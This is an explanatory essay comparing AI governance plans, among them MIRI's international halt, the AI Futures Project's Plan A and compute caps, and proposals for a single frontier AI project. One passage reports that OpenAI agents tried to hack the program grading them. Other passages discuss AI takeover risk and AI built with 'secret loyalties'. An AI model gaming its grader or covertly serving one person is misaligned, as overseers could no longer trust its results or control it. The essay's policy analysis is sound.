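Hendrycks and Khoja still considered MAIM the best way to keep the peace in September 2025. Other positions of the Center for AI Safety and its advocacy arm fit the same strategy, though they don't concern MAIM directly. The advocacy arm endorsed the Chip Security Act, which would help with nonproliferation. In November 2026, the center organized a statement criticizing Anthropic for racing to build self-improving AI, which MAIM is mainly meant to deter.

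Two of the three RAND commentators have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, share some information, stay roughly level in AI, and make their societies much harder to harm. He proposes hiding, dispersing and defending data centers so that nobody could destroy them in a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

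This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, under which rivals would leave their projects exposed. In the example, Mazarr's measures would move Arvenia from the first row of the table to the third, where sabotage no longer deters it. He accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly across fields, so that no country could suddenly dominate the rest. Belmark would then have little to fear from Arvenia's project. But if he is wrong, his measures would make it safer for a country to seek dominance. He wrote before the speed-up that Amodei reported in September, which makes a sudden leap somewhat easier to imagine.

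Patell and Guest want the United States to reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could promise this publicly, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow, or change who in government may use the most powerful systems. In the example, if Belmark expected to lose 40 from Arvenia's victory instead of 100, it would attack only if its chance of success were at least 75 percent, up from 30 percent.

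A state with overwhelming power could break its promises with few consequences, and a new president might want to. Patell and Guest acknowledge both problems but think restraint could still work, because rivals will be unsure whether AI can bring dominance at all and may need only modest reassurance to decide against a war. But no promise about American intentions would reassure a government that mainly feared the Americans would lose control of their AI.

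## MIRI's halt and the AI Futures Project's slowdown

If a government mainly fears that any developer of superintelligence would lose control of it, the simplest remedy is for nobody to develop it. MIRI has drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from doing so, which could stay in force for decades. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 forecast "AI 2027," also thinks AI companies are moving far too fast, but its plan would let dozens of them keep developing AI slowly and in public, under a deal between the United States and China.

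### What MIRI's agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues published the agreement in November 2025. It sets rules for training runs according to how much computation they use. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, gives the same limits and a separate one for post-training, in which a developer refines a model after its main training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
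| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are far below the compute used to train frontier models. Grok 4 used about 500 times the upper limit, and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that needed relatively little infrastructure, used about four times what the agreement would allow. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

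Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, would have to put them in a monitored facility. A well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about 16 H100s. It would need about two years to reach the upper limit, but it could pass 10²² in a week, and the authorities might never know that someone had skipped the approval process.

Governments would first have to find existing chips. Police and intelligence agencies would search for them using sales records, power consumption, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips, and would start by checking whether they were training new models or only running old ones. A facility that could not show which it was doing would have to shut down.

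A developer planning a training run between the two main compute limits would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve. They could ask to see the model at set points during training, and the agreement's technical staff could pause the run if something alarmed them.

Better algorithms would keep improving models under any cap on compute, so the agreement also restricts research on more efficient AI chips, ways of spreading training across many sites, and methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Some of this work could continue under review, and the rest would be illegal to conduct or share. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so inspectors could interview many of them. Inspectors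 would also check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

MIRI cites the precedent of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thought of it. But a dangerous idea in machine learning is harder to recognize than a bomb design, because a method that halves the cost of training a medical model may do the same for a general one. MIRI's team has acknowledged that it does not yet have good answers about the details, so this part of the agreement is the least developed, though it is also one of the most necessary.

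### Who could say no

The agreement would create two bodies. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide everything unanimously. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and keep the limits up to date, and the Council could veto its decisions. The technical body's director could change key limits in an emergency, but the changes would last only 30 days without the Council's approval. Fundamental changes would require an amendment that every Council member accepted, and all signatories would review the agreement every three years.

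An earlier draft, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relied on a much more centralized international authority. In the November version, the technical body helps states coordinate, while the United States and China do most of the checking with their own intelligence services. This makes the agreement easier for two suspicious governments to accept, since neither has to trust an international inspectorate, but it also gives everyone else less influence.

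So nobody could build superintelligence, although any number of developers could train small models. Companies and universities would still own their chips. A training run or a change in the rules would need approval from both the US and Chinese governments.

In Arvenia, an invented country, six companies keep their chips in forty data centers. Under the agreement, the companies would move those chips into a smaller number of inspected sites. They could keep selling access to their current models but could not train frontier successors. Neither a merger nor a joint laboratory with China would get around the ban, which also binds governments. The agreement therefore centralizes chips and authority without centralizing development. Arvenia's government would have no veto over any of this unless the Council admitted it as a member.

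Scher and colleagues considered and rejected a joint global project, licensing, defensive technology and an American race to build superintelligence first because, they argue, nobody knows how to align superintelligence with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body." An international laboratory might be more cautious than a company and would not have to race, but it would still have to solve the alignment problem. If the United States and China later wanted such a laboratory, they would have to amend the agreement.

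### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but ignored everyone else, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the agreement also has to restrain countries that haven't signed it.

Members would first offer holdouts inducements, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They would deny holdouts advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and could add sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. If these measures failed, the agreement would recognize a member's right to carry out a narrow cyber or military operation against a facility developing superintelligence. The attacker would have to limit harm to others, explain its reasons publicly and stop once the forbidden work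 stopped. The Executive Council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

This threat resembles MAIM but adds a written red line and inspections, both of which MIRI's Abecassis, who co-wrote the agreement, found missing from MAIM. The threat is most credible against a smaller country. The United States and China together could stop almost anyone from buying enough chips, and few governments would risk confronting both.

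The agreement is much weaker when the suspect is the United States or China. A state has five days to answer a formal inquiry, after which the Council may arbitrate, but those two countries are the Council's only members and it decides unanimously, so it can't easily condemn either of them. Either could also withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to cooperate while the other states made sure it did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. It's hard to see who would make either country give up its chips if it had decided to leave. The two would stay in the agreement mainly because each could see the other preparing to cheat and could respond in kind.

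### The costs MIRI accepts

Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge that under their plan the world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and AI companies and their investors would lose money. They also say that the plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk." It gathers AI infrastructure in a few places and has governments monitor training runs and keep track of researchers, which an abusive government could exploit.

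MIRI defends its halt by arguing that the alternative is worse. It expects that on the current path a private company, perhaps in partnership with the government, would build superintelligence with little public oversight. Between one and ten people might then control the most powerful technology in history. MIRI argues that a halt would prevent this and give societies time to decide who should control superintelligence if anyone eventually builds it. It suggests limiting abuse of the halt itself through shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

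That defense works if superintelligence is near and someone could control it, because a registry of chips would then be a minor danger by comparison. If superintelligence is decades away, people would live under the monitoring for a long time to avoid a concentration of power that was not imminent. MIRI's main argument doesn't depend on anyone controlling superintelligence, however, because it expects that AI built with present methods would escape control and probably kill everyone.

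The agreement may also now need to be stricter than Scher and colleagues proposed. They thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, and their paper still described it as sufficient "if implemented today" when a conference published it in July 2026. But the agreement relies mainly on limiting training, and they warned that AI able to do much of AI research would require more invasive limits on running models too. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already moving in that direction, so by the paper's reasoning, governments would probably now need those limits as well.

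They accept that neither Washington nor Beijing is ready to sign, and they propose reaching an agreement in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for certain attacks, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. Next they would open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. Binding limits would come only after both had tested the inspection methods. A crisis could shorten this process, but that would leave less time for testing.

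MIRI's earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compares this path with three others. In MIRI's preferred scenario, "Off Switch and Halt," countries build the means to shut down dangerous AI, then agree to use them. The alternatives are a US national project that wins control of AI development worldwide, light regulation of companies, and a world in which states threaten to sabotage each other. MIRI judges all four by the risk of losing control of AI, misuse, war and permanent authoritarian rule.

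A US national project therefore ranks below a halt, and the draft agreement effectively rules it out by calling prevention "the only acceptable solution." It might well reduce misuse, since fewer people would have access to the most dangerous models. But it would give rivals a motive for war, and it would have to align superintelligence while racing them. If it succeeded, a few people would hold extraordinary power.

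### Plan A keeps many developers

The AI Futures Project calls MIRI's approach "Plan S" and its own preferred approach "Plan A." The project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, sets out Plan A as a year-by-year story. The authors try to predict what would happen if governments adopted the plan, but they don't predict that governments will. They chose to write a story because they think most AI policies sound plausible until someone tries to describe in detail how those policies would succeed.

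In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Countries declare their computing infrastructure, and then everyone temporarily stops training new models, according to *Executive summary*, an outside account of the plan. Inspectors would confirm that chips were running only existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency," which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms, though not their models' weights. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's release post.

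Plan A calls for more frontier developers, with dozens of companies around the world catching up and then advancing together. It warns that if only one company had superintelligence, a tiny group or a single person would control it for months and could take over the world. MIRI has much the same fear but would respond by preventing anyone from having superintelligence.

Transparency is also meant to slow the race, since a company gains little from hurrying toward a better algorithm if its competitors can read about it the same week. Governments would steer companies toward relying mainly on more compute to improve their models, which inspectors can see and ration. Governments would have much less control over ideas, and the plan doesn't try to keep those secret. If someone found a way to build dangerous AI on a small cluster, everyone would therefore learn how to do it, which MIRI's research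 ban is meant to prevent.

Private companies would develop AI, while governments would jointly decide how fast they could go. The deal is backed by governments' ability to destroy one another's AI chips, a threat called "mutually assured compute destruction" that is related to MAIM.

That threat is a poor tool for ordinary disputes. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that can learn on the job from small amounts of data. The method could be very profitable but also dangerous, so governments disagree about whether to allow it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A gives them no way to settle this short of destruction. Such disputes would be routine, because hundreds of research results might fall near the line between allowed and banned research. MIRI's agreement at least has deadlines and an arbitrator, although its Council could deadlock over the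 same question.

A reader who commented on the release post doubted that companies would stay private. If American leaders believed in superintelligence strongly enough to make a deal with China, they might take over the companies, which would also be popular with voters who dislike them. The authors would oppose this, but nothing in a deal about compute would prevent it. A takeover would be easier once officials had a full list of the chips and what each was doing.

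Plan A also allows the world's stock of chips to grow about a hundredfold by 2033. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal collapsed, developers would have far more compute for automating research, and AI might improve ten times as fast as it would have without the delay. The extra decade of safety research would have to be good enough to make up for that. Limiting chip production and relying less on controlling algorithms would reduce the problem, and some readers of the plan prefer this variant.

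### Slowing down by moving compute

Neither plan can start soon, so the AI Futures Project has also proposed measures that the United States could take by itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies move chips away from research on making AI more capable and use them for customers and safety instead. To show that they had really done this, companies would publish audited accounts of their computing:

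1. The company records every job on its chips, including how long it ran, who ran it and which model and data it used.
2. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. A job that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.
3. The company publishes the share of compute that went to each purpose, and an independent auditor verifies it.

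The table shows how a company with 100,000 chips might use them before and after a moderate slowdown if it divided them as in Larsen and Dean's example.

| Use | Chips before | Chips after |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64,000 | 19,000 |
| Customer use that the company also trains on | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Other customer use | 19,000 | 51,000 |
| Filters against misuse | 4,000 | 11,000 |
| Safety and other research | 4,000 | 11,000 |
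| Idle | 7,000 | 7,000 |

All the company's chips stay in use, except for the usual idle ones, and more than twice as many as before earn money from customers. The company therefore loses less than it would if it had to switch the chips off. The compute that counts toward capabilities, which is the sum of the first two rows, falls from 66,000 chips to 20,000. The main proposal is stricter, with a cap of 15 percent, or 15,000 chips.

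That cap would cut the compute for capabilities research by 77 percent, but progress would slow by less than that. Researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. They would also still have their own ideas and the help of AI models, which become more useful as they improve. If, for illustration, the speed of research were proportional to the square root of compute, the company would advance at about 48 percent of its former speed with 23 percent of its former compute.

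Two other things would weaken the slowdown. The cap is a percentage, so a company that buys more chips can use more of them for capabilities research. With 440,000 chips, 15 percent would be 66,000, the same number the company used for capabilities before. Safety research can also improve capabilities by accident. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) models a rule that leaves 5 percent of compute for capabilities research and 25 percent for safety. It assumes that the safety work would improve capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, doubling the effective allowance.

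Larsen and Dean give a rough estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) by a year. They consider this delay "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover," so they want governments to use the year to put Plan A or Plan S in place.

A year is also longer than the six months that MIRI expected China to be behind if the United States stopped. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies learn by copying the outputs of American models and stealing algorithms. That is probably true to some extent, but a Chinese company that was close behind could still use its own research to take the lead.

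The audits have to be good, because a company could secretly run capabilities research on a few thousand chips that it had reported as serving customers. In a supplement to the proposal, Larsen and Dean concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, the company in the example could hide 6,000 chips. With its permitted 15,000, it would have 21,000, which is 40 percent more than the cap allows but still far fewer than the 66,000 it started with.

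Other ways of slowing down need the same audits. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can evade almost any limit by breaking it on chips that nobody checks. For example, a company could get around a waiting period like Amodei's by letting its new model do research in a data center the auditors had never seen. The August proposals would extend the wait to around nine months.

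A cap on every company's capabilities research would leave the number of companies unchanged, but it would not make their positions equal. A company with five times as many chips as its competitor would still have five times as many for research. Newcomers often compete by devoting an unusually large share of their compute to research, and the cap would make it harder for smaller companies to catch up this way.

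The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Independent assessors with full access to a company would estimate the chance that its work in the coming period would cause a catastrophe, and the government would stop the company from exceeding a set level of risk. A company could then move quickly when it had good evidence of safety and would have to stop when its models misbehaved. A fixed cap on compute gains most of its time early, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research, instead of later, when the time is needed.

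In the group's example, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if development goes at full speed. A well-run American limit that keeps the country ahead of China still leaves it at about 40 percent. The group suggests an allowance of about 1 percent a month as an illustration. An official could also abuse such estimates by pressuring assessors to rate a company he disliked as too risky, whereas a percentage of compute is the same for every company.

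### How each plan would end

MIRI and the AI Futures Project both expect that people may eventually build superintelligence, but they disagree about how to reach the point where it would be safe. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving problems, experts should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments should be able to prevent misuse. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. None of these conditions includes a number or a date, and the United States and China would both have to agree that the world had met them.

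Plan A's defenders consider this a poor exit plan. They argue that alignment researchers learn by experimenting on capable models, so a ban on AI research would also hold back the work that is supposed to end the ban. They would keep making models more capable as long as people could demonstrably control them, and use those models as research assistants. They accept that a halt might need to last decades, but object to planning on the assumption that it will need to.

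Supporters of a halt reply that Plan A has no better exit strategy. MIRI's agreement creates a body that can relax the rules once someone presents good evidence of safety, and supporters argue that people with that evidence will be better placed to set the conditions for doing so. The agreement also lets its technical body approve training runs for safety research, so some of that work could continue. Plan A's defenders answer that once such a body started approving ever larger runs, the world would be following Plan A anyway. This is largely right, and the two plans therefore seem to differ mainly in where they start.

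MIRI and the AI Futures Project differ on whether AI weaker than superintelligence can safely do much of the alignment research. MIRI thinks a model strong enough to solve alignment may already be dangerous, and that researchers could not easily tell whether its answers were honest. The OpenAI agents that tried to hack the program grading them are a reason to take this concern seriously. But AI can be useful without solving the whole problem. If it can run experiments that people can check, stopping well below that level would waste some of the time gained by a halt.

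The groups also disagree about how long any agreement would last. The AI Futures Project has run war games of international halts, and the agreements often broke down. A long halt gives a secret project more time to succeed, and success would bring a greater advantage if everyone else had stopped. Under Plan A, a hidden project with 100,000 chips would compete with more advanced public ones. But Plan A could also collapse, and Forethought objects that developers would then have far more chips to race with.

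Someone who expects an agreement to last only five or ten years should care a great deal about how much useful research gets done in that time and how much compute remains at the end. Plan A would probably produce more useful research, while MIRI's plan would leave less compute. Someone who thinks governments can enforce an agreement for several decades has less reason to accept the risks of continued development.

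For now, the disagreement has little effect on what either group asks governments to do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China over either Plan A or Plan S. He would have American companies resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. Negotiators could agree on a pause and inspections first, and wouldn't have to choose between the plans until someone asked for permission to train a more capable model.

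## Whether one project should build frontier AI

MIRI would ban frontier AI development, while the AI Futures Project would let dozens of companies pursue it slowly. Others with similar fears have proposed allowing only one organization to build frontier AI. Forethought has examined this idea most closely, and in a 2024 note it tentatively argued against a single Western project.

### The case for a single project

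The main reason someone might want only one developer, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), is that it could take time to fix a dangerous model without being overtaken. If a developer with a competitor three months behind found that its newest model was becoming dangerous and took four months to fix it, it would give the lead to a company that may be less careful. Bostrom doesn't take a side on whether there should be only one developer. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds that a monopoly could put off the uses of AI with the most military value and ban some of them altogether.

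Advocates also think one project would be easier to oversee. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that testing a finished model is too late, because a model could become dangerous during training. They think overseers would have to watch training constantly and be able to abort it, and that this requires putting all advanced development in one facility. That conclusion doesn't follow, because evaluators embedded in several companies could do the same if they were given the power to stop training.

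A single site would also be easier to guard. MAGIC's computers would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate groups after strict background checks. Companies might struggle to match this security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that developers may be unable to protect their models' weights from a determined state without government help.

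Competing companies repeat some of each other's safety research and keep some of it secret, whereas colleagues on one project could share everything. A public project could also answer to the public. Miotti and Wasil (2023) write in *Taking control* that MAGIC would bring highly dangerous AI under democratic oversight, and that development would go ahead only when world leaders and experts had judged it safe. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage similarly favors a "CERN for AI," in which many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian effort.

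The argument about racing is the most persuasive of these, but it works only if the project has no competitors. Bostrom points out that a joint laboratory would not by itself get rid of competing companies or national programs. Governments would have to ban those separately, and if they could agree on a worldwide ban, they would already have solved much of the problem.

Secrecy and public accountability also conflict. Hausenloy and his co-authors cite the Manhattan Project, which the US military kept secret from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Bostrom uses the same project as a warning. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died, when Soviet spies had already been inside it for some time.

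### Who has argued for one, and in what form

The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is the purest version of the single-project idea. An international treaty would allow only MAGIC to train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that MIRI's draft agreement later applied to everyone. Cloud companies would block larger training runs elsewhere, but work on narrow systems such as medical imaging would continue. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for equally capable designs that were provably safe. It would build stronger models only if it found them, and member states would share the benefits.

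Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many research groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. As a fallback, they suggest fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They have little evidence that safer designs can match today's models. They also don't discuss whether governments would agree to their main plan, which they present as one possible solution among several.

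Andrea Miotti, one of the three, later founded ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. Under its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, governments would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then create international institutions to keep the ban from collapsing, and finally develop powerful AI that people can control. Miotti explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that the 20-year figure is meant partly to make planners check whether their measures would work for that long.

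This plan gives a single project a much smaller role. Private companies could keep developing AI under license, and an agency modeled on the IAEA would monitor compute. A joint laboratory called GUARD would do research too risky for companies and share results with member countries after showing that those results were safe. When asked whether such controls would be authoritarian, Miotti compared them to the ban on people building nuclear weapons at home. He thinks that letting dangerous AI spread would eventually require far more surveillance than controlling it now.

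ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks individual countries to ban superintelligence first and then build support for a treaty. ControlAI, Miotti's organization, is now closer to MIRI's proposed halt than to MAGIC. It's unclear how far Hausenloy and Dennis still support their MAGIC proposal.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling superintelligence at OpenAI, predicted in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would not leave such an important military technology to start-ups. He described this mainly as a forecast, but he also argued that only the government could protect the technology from China, and that a secure American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe. He thought companies might take part under contract, as aircraft makers do with the Pentagon.

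So far Washington has left AI development to private companies, although Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true. He now runs an investment fund and may no longer hold every part of that view. MAGIC would be a monopoly intended to slow AI development, while Aschenbrenner's project would aim to stay ahead of a rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM partly because they expected China to sabotage a project like his. The proposals from Hassabis and from OpenAI in 2023 are closer to MAGIC, but neither clearly rules out other developers.

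Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a US project is likely or desirable, but sets out what would make one safer:

- Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model.
- Staff and leaders could both trigger an emergency pause, and developers would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage.
- A team that did not manage the risks itself would estimate the chance of catastrophe.
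- Staff who disagreed could have someone else argue their case, so that they could stay anonymous.
- Urgent warnings would go straight to the top, as they do in CRITIC, a US intelligence system that cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project's leaders to be willing to give up on building AGI quickly if they find they can't do it safely. That would be hard for people whom Congress had hired to beat China.

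### Racing and security under one Western project

Forethought compared several Western companies with a single Western project, which it assumed would work closely with the US government. It expected less racing within the West under one project, but perhaps not much less, because teams inside the project might still compete and governments could reduce racing between companies through regulation. Competition can also make AI safer, since companies have reasons to expose each other's failures, publish safety research and sell products that customers trust.

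Pooling American chips could either increase or reduce racing with China. It might reduce racing by speeding up American development, because a country with a bigger lead can slow down when AI becomes dangerous without being overtaken. But China might respond by pooling its own chips. The invented countries from earlier illustrate how much that response matters. Suppose Arvenia's leading company would reach AGI in 24 months and Belmark's in 30, and that merging a country's AI companies speeds up its development by 25 percent.

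| Scenario | Arvenia reaches AGI | Belmark reaches AGI | Arvenia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country merges its companies | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Only Arvenia does | 19.2 months | 30 months | 10.8 months |
| Both do | 19.2 months | 24 months | 4.8 months |
| Both do, and bureaucracy costs Arvenia a tenth of its speed | 21.3 months | 24 months | 2.7 months |

If each country merges its own companies, Arvenia ends up with a smaller lead than it started with, because the same speed-up saves more time for the country with further to go. Belmark would need to speed up by only about 19 percent to cancel Arvenia's gain from merging.

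Forethought lists other ways the plan could backfire. A large project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. If a government had justified the project as a way to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a long lead. But China may have too few chips to respond effectively, which Forethought accepts would weaken its argument.

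Whether one project would be more secure is similarly uncertain. It would have fewer systems to defend, and more money and government expertise to defend them. It would also be a more tempting target, so rivals might attack it harder and sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require them to pay for it themselves.

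Whether a single project would reduce the risk of model theft depends on how many companies' models are worth stealing. Suppose six companies each have a 10 percent chance of having their best model stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. If all six models are equally worth stealing, the relevant risk is the 47 percent chance that at least one is stolen. A single project would then be safer even if spies tried so hard that it had a 30 percent chance of losing its model. If only the leader's model matters, the relevant risk is 10 percent, and the single project would be worse.

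Forethought thinks centralization would be more useful for keeping AI from terrorists and weaker states than from China. China has some of the most capable spies, and a single American project would give them even more reason to try to steal the technology.

### Why concentrated power decided it

Forethought was much more confident that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no competitor with the expertise to notice and expose anything it did wrong. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI, because it wouldn't have to compete for customers with good products and low prices. If it kept its most powerful systems for itself, everyone else would be weaker, and the difference would matter far more with future AI than with today's chatbots.

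One project would also become more entangled with the government, because the president and senior officials could give it all the attention they would otherwise divide among several companies. This would make a coup easier. A small group could control the most advanced AI, and perhaps build in "secret loyalties" so that it covertly serves a particular person. With competitors gone, few people outside the project could detect this.

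Designers of a centralized project could let private companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. Forethought judged these safeguards weaker than real competition. A company with competitors loses business if it withholds its product, whereas a monopoly that breaks a rule loses only if someone enforces the rule. Forethought had seen no plan that convincingly explained what would stop a centralized project from ignoring the safeguards once it had become extremely powerful.

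The note's best guess is therefore that centralization is "probably net bad." It calls itself rough and says that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good. It also says that how well either arrangement is run probably matters more than the number of projects. Both arrangements depend on a competent US government, and a government that could run a single project well could probably also regulate several companies well.

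The authors would reconsider if any of the following turned out to be true:

- Only a single project could be made secure enough.
- Governments could not regulate away dangerous racing between Western companies.
- China would speed up less than the United States, so that centralizing increased the American lead.
- Someone designed a single project that would reliably sell its AI widely and resist a coup.
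- The danger of AI takeover, or of weapons spreading, was large enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power.
- A good single project was politically achievable, or the achievable arrangements with several companies were bad.
- Centralization was going to happen anyway.

In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies agreed that they should slow down, but few binding rules have followed. On the second point, this slightly favors centralization, although Congress has barely begun to consider Amodei's proposals.

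### How the risk of losing control changes the answer

Forethought's authors put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent and acknowledged that many people's estimates are higher. Someone who thinks the danger is greater might accept more concentrated power to reduce that danger, but whether they should depends on how much safer one project would be.

The table shows how centralizing would change the total chance of disaster, in percentage points. The figures are based on three assumptions: centralizing adds five percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, such a dictatorship would be as bad as an AI takeover, and the two never happen together.

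| Chance of AI takeover with several developers | One project cuts it by a quarter | One project cuts it by a twentieth | One project raises it by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | +3.0 | +4.6 | +5.8 |
| 40% | −5.0 | +3.0 | +9.0 |
| 75% | −13.8 | +1.3 | +12.5 |

If the risk of AI takeover is 8 percent, centralizing is a mistake in every column. If one project would cut that risk by a quarter, centralizing becomes worthwhile once the risk is above 20 percent, or above 10 percent for someone who considers dictatorship only half as bad as takeover. But if one project would barely help, even a 75 percent risk of takeover doesn't justify it. And if it would provoke a more reckless race with China, centralizing looks worse as the danger from AI increases.

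Forethought's own view was close to the second column, because it did not expect centralizing to significantly reduce the risk of takeover. MAGIC's supporters can more plausibly claim the first column, because a worldwide ban would leave the project with no competitors. A US project would still be racing China, so it belongs in one of the other two columns, which is consistent with MIRI ranking it below a halt.

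### Whether centralization is coming anyway

Forethought doubted that AI development will inevitably end up in one project, and answered three arguments that it will. It agreed with those who argue that, if centralization is inevitable, it is sensible to help design a good project early.

Rising training costs reduce the number of developers and may eventually leave only one, though more than one could remain. Suppose that building AGI costs each company $100 billion and that the total revenue is $250 billion. Two companies could split the revenue evenly and each make a profit, while three would each lose money. Competition may also produce enough new ideas to make up for the duplicated work, and antitrust law discourages monopolies. The evidence so far supports Forethought's view, since costs have risen enormously and leading American labs are still rarely more than a few months apart in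 capability.

A second argument is that the first company to automate AI research could pull so far ahead that nobody could resist it, an outcome called a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought took this danger very seriously but thought governments could make it very unlikely. Governments could inspect how the leader trains and uses its AI, require it to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or make it sell the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. The last measure would limit the leader's advantage but would also give thieves more places to steal a dangerous model from.

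Finally, the government may want control for reasons of national security, but it can have a great deal of control without combining AI development into one project. Bostrom gives the example of Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other defense companies. The US government is their main customer, stations its own employees in their plants, limits foreign ownership and can require them to put its orders first. There are still several of these companies, and they remain privately owned. He warns that AI companies would be more vulnerable to a government takeover, because they could make immense profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work.

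Forethought's later paper, *AGI and World Government* (2026), is less reassuring on this point. It predicts that if a private company were the first to build AGI, its government would intervene and hurriedly set up a government project without involving other countries. This prediction is for a world where AI improves extremely quickly after AGI. If progress is slower, the government has more time to regulate and less reason to take over.

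### An international project among democracies

*AGI and World Government* explains why someone who fears concentrated power might still want a government-led project. Whoever builds AGI first has to decide whose instructions it will ultimately follow, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If that AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the board might be able to disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from catching up, which would in effect make the board a world government.

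If one AI project were to become a de facto world government, starting with several competing companies would not prevent concentrated power. One of them would still win, so it matters who controls the winner. A private company's AI would probably serve its chief executive, board or largest shareholders. Forethought prefers a coalition of democratic governments, because each member would resist another's attempt to take over. It says the possibility of a de facto world government makes such a coalition more attractive, though other considerations could still outweigh this.

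*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* goes further and tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option. The main doubts are that such an organization would be bureaucratic and unusual, and would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. This is less of a reversal of the 2024 analysis than it seems, because that analysis mainly compared such companies with a project close to the US government.

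The proposed design copies Intelsat, the treaty organization through which governments jointly built a communications satellite network. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and votes. Eight other founders, chosen because they already share intelligence or are essential to making chips, would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that cooperate, and the rest would be for sale, including to companies, which would have no vote. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the AI.

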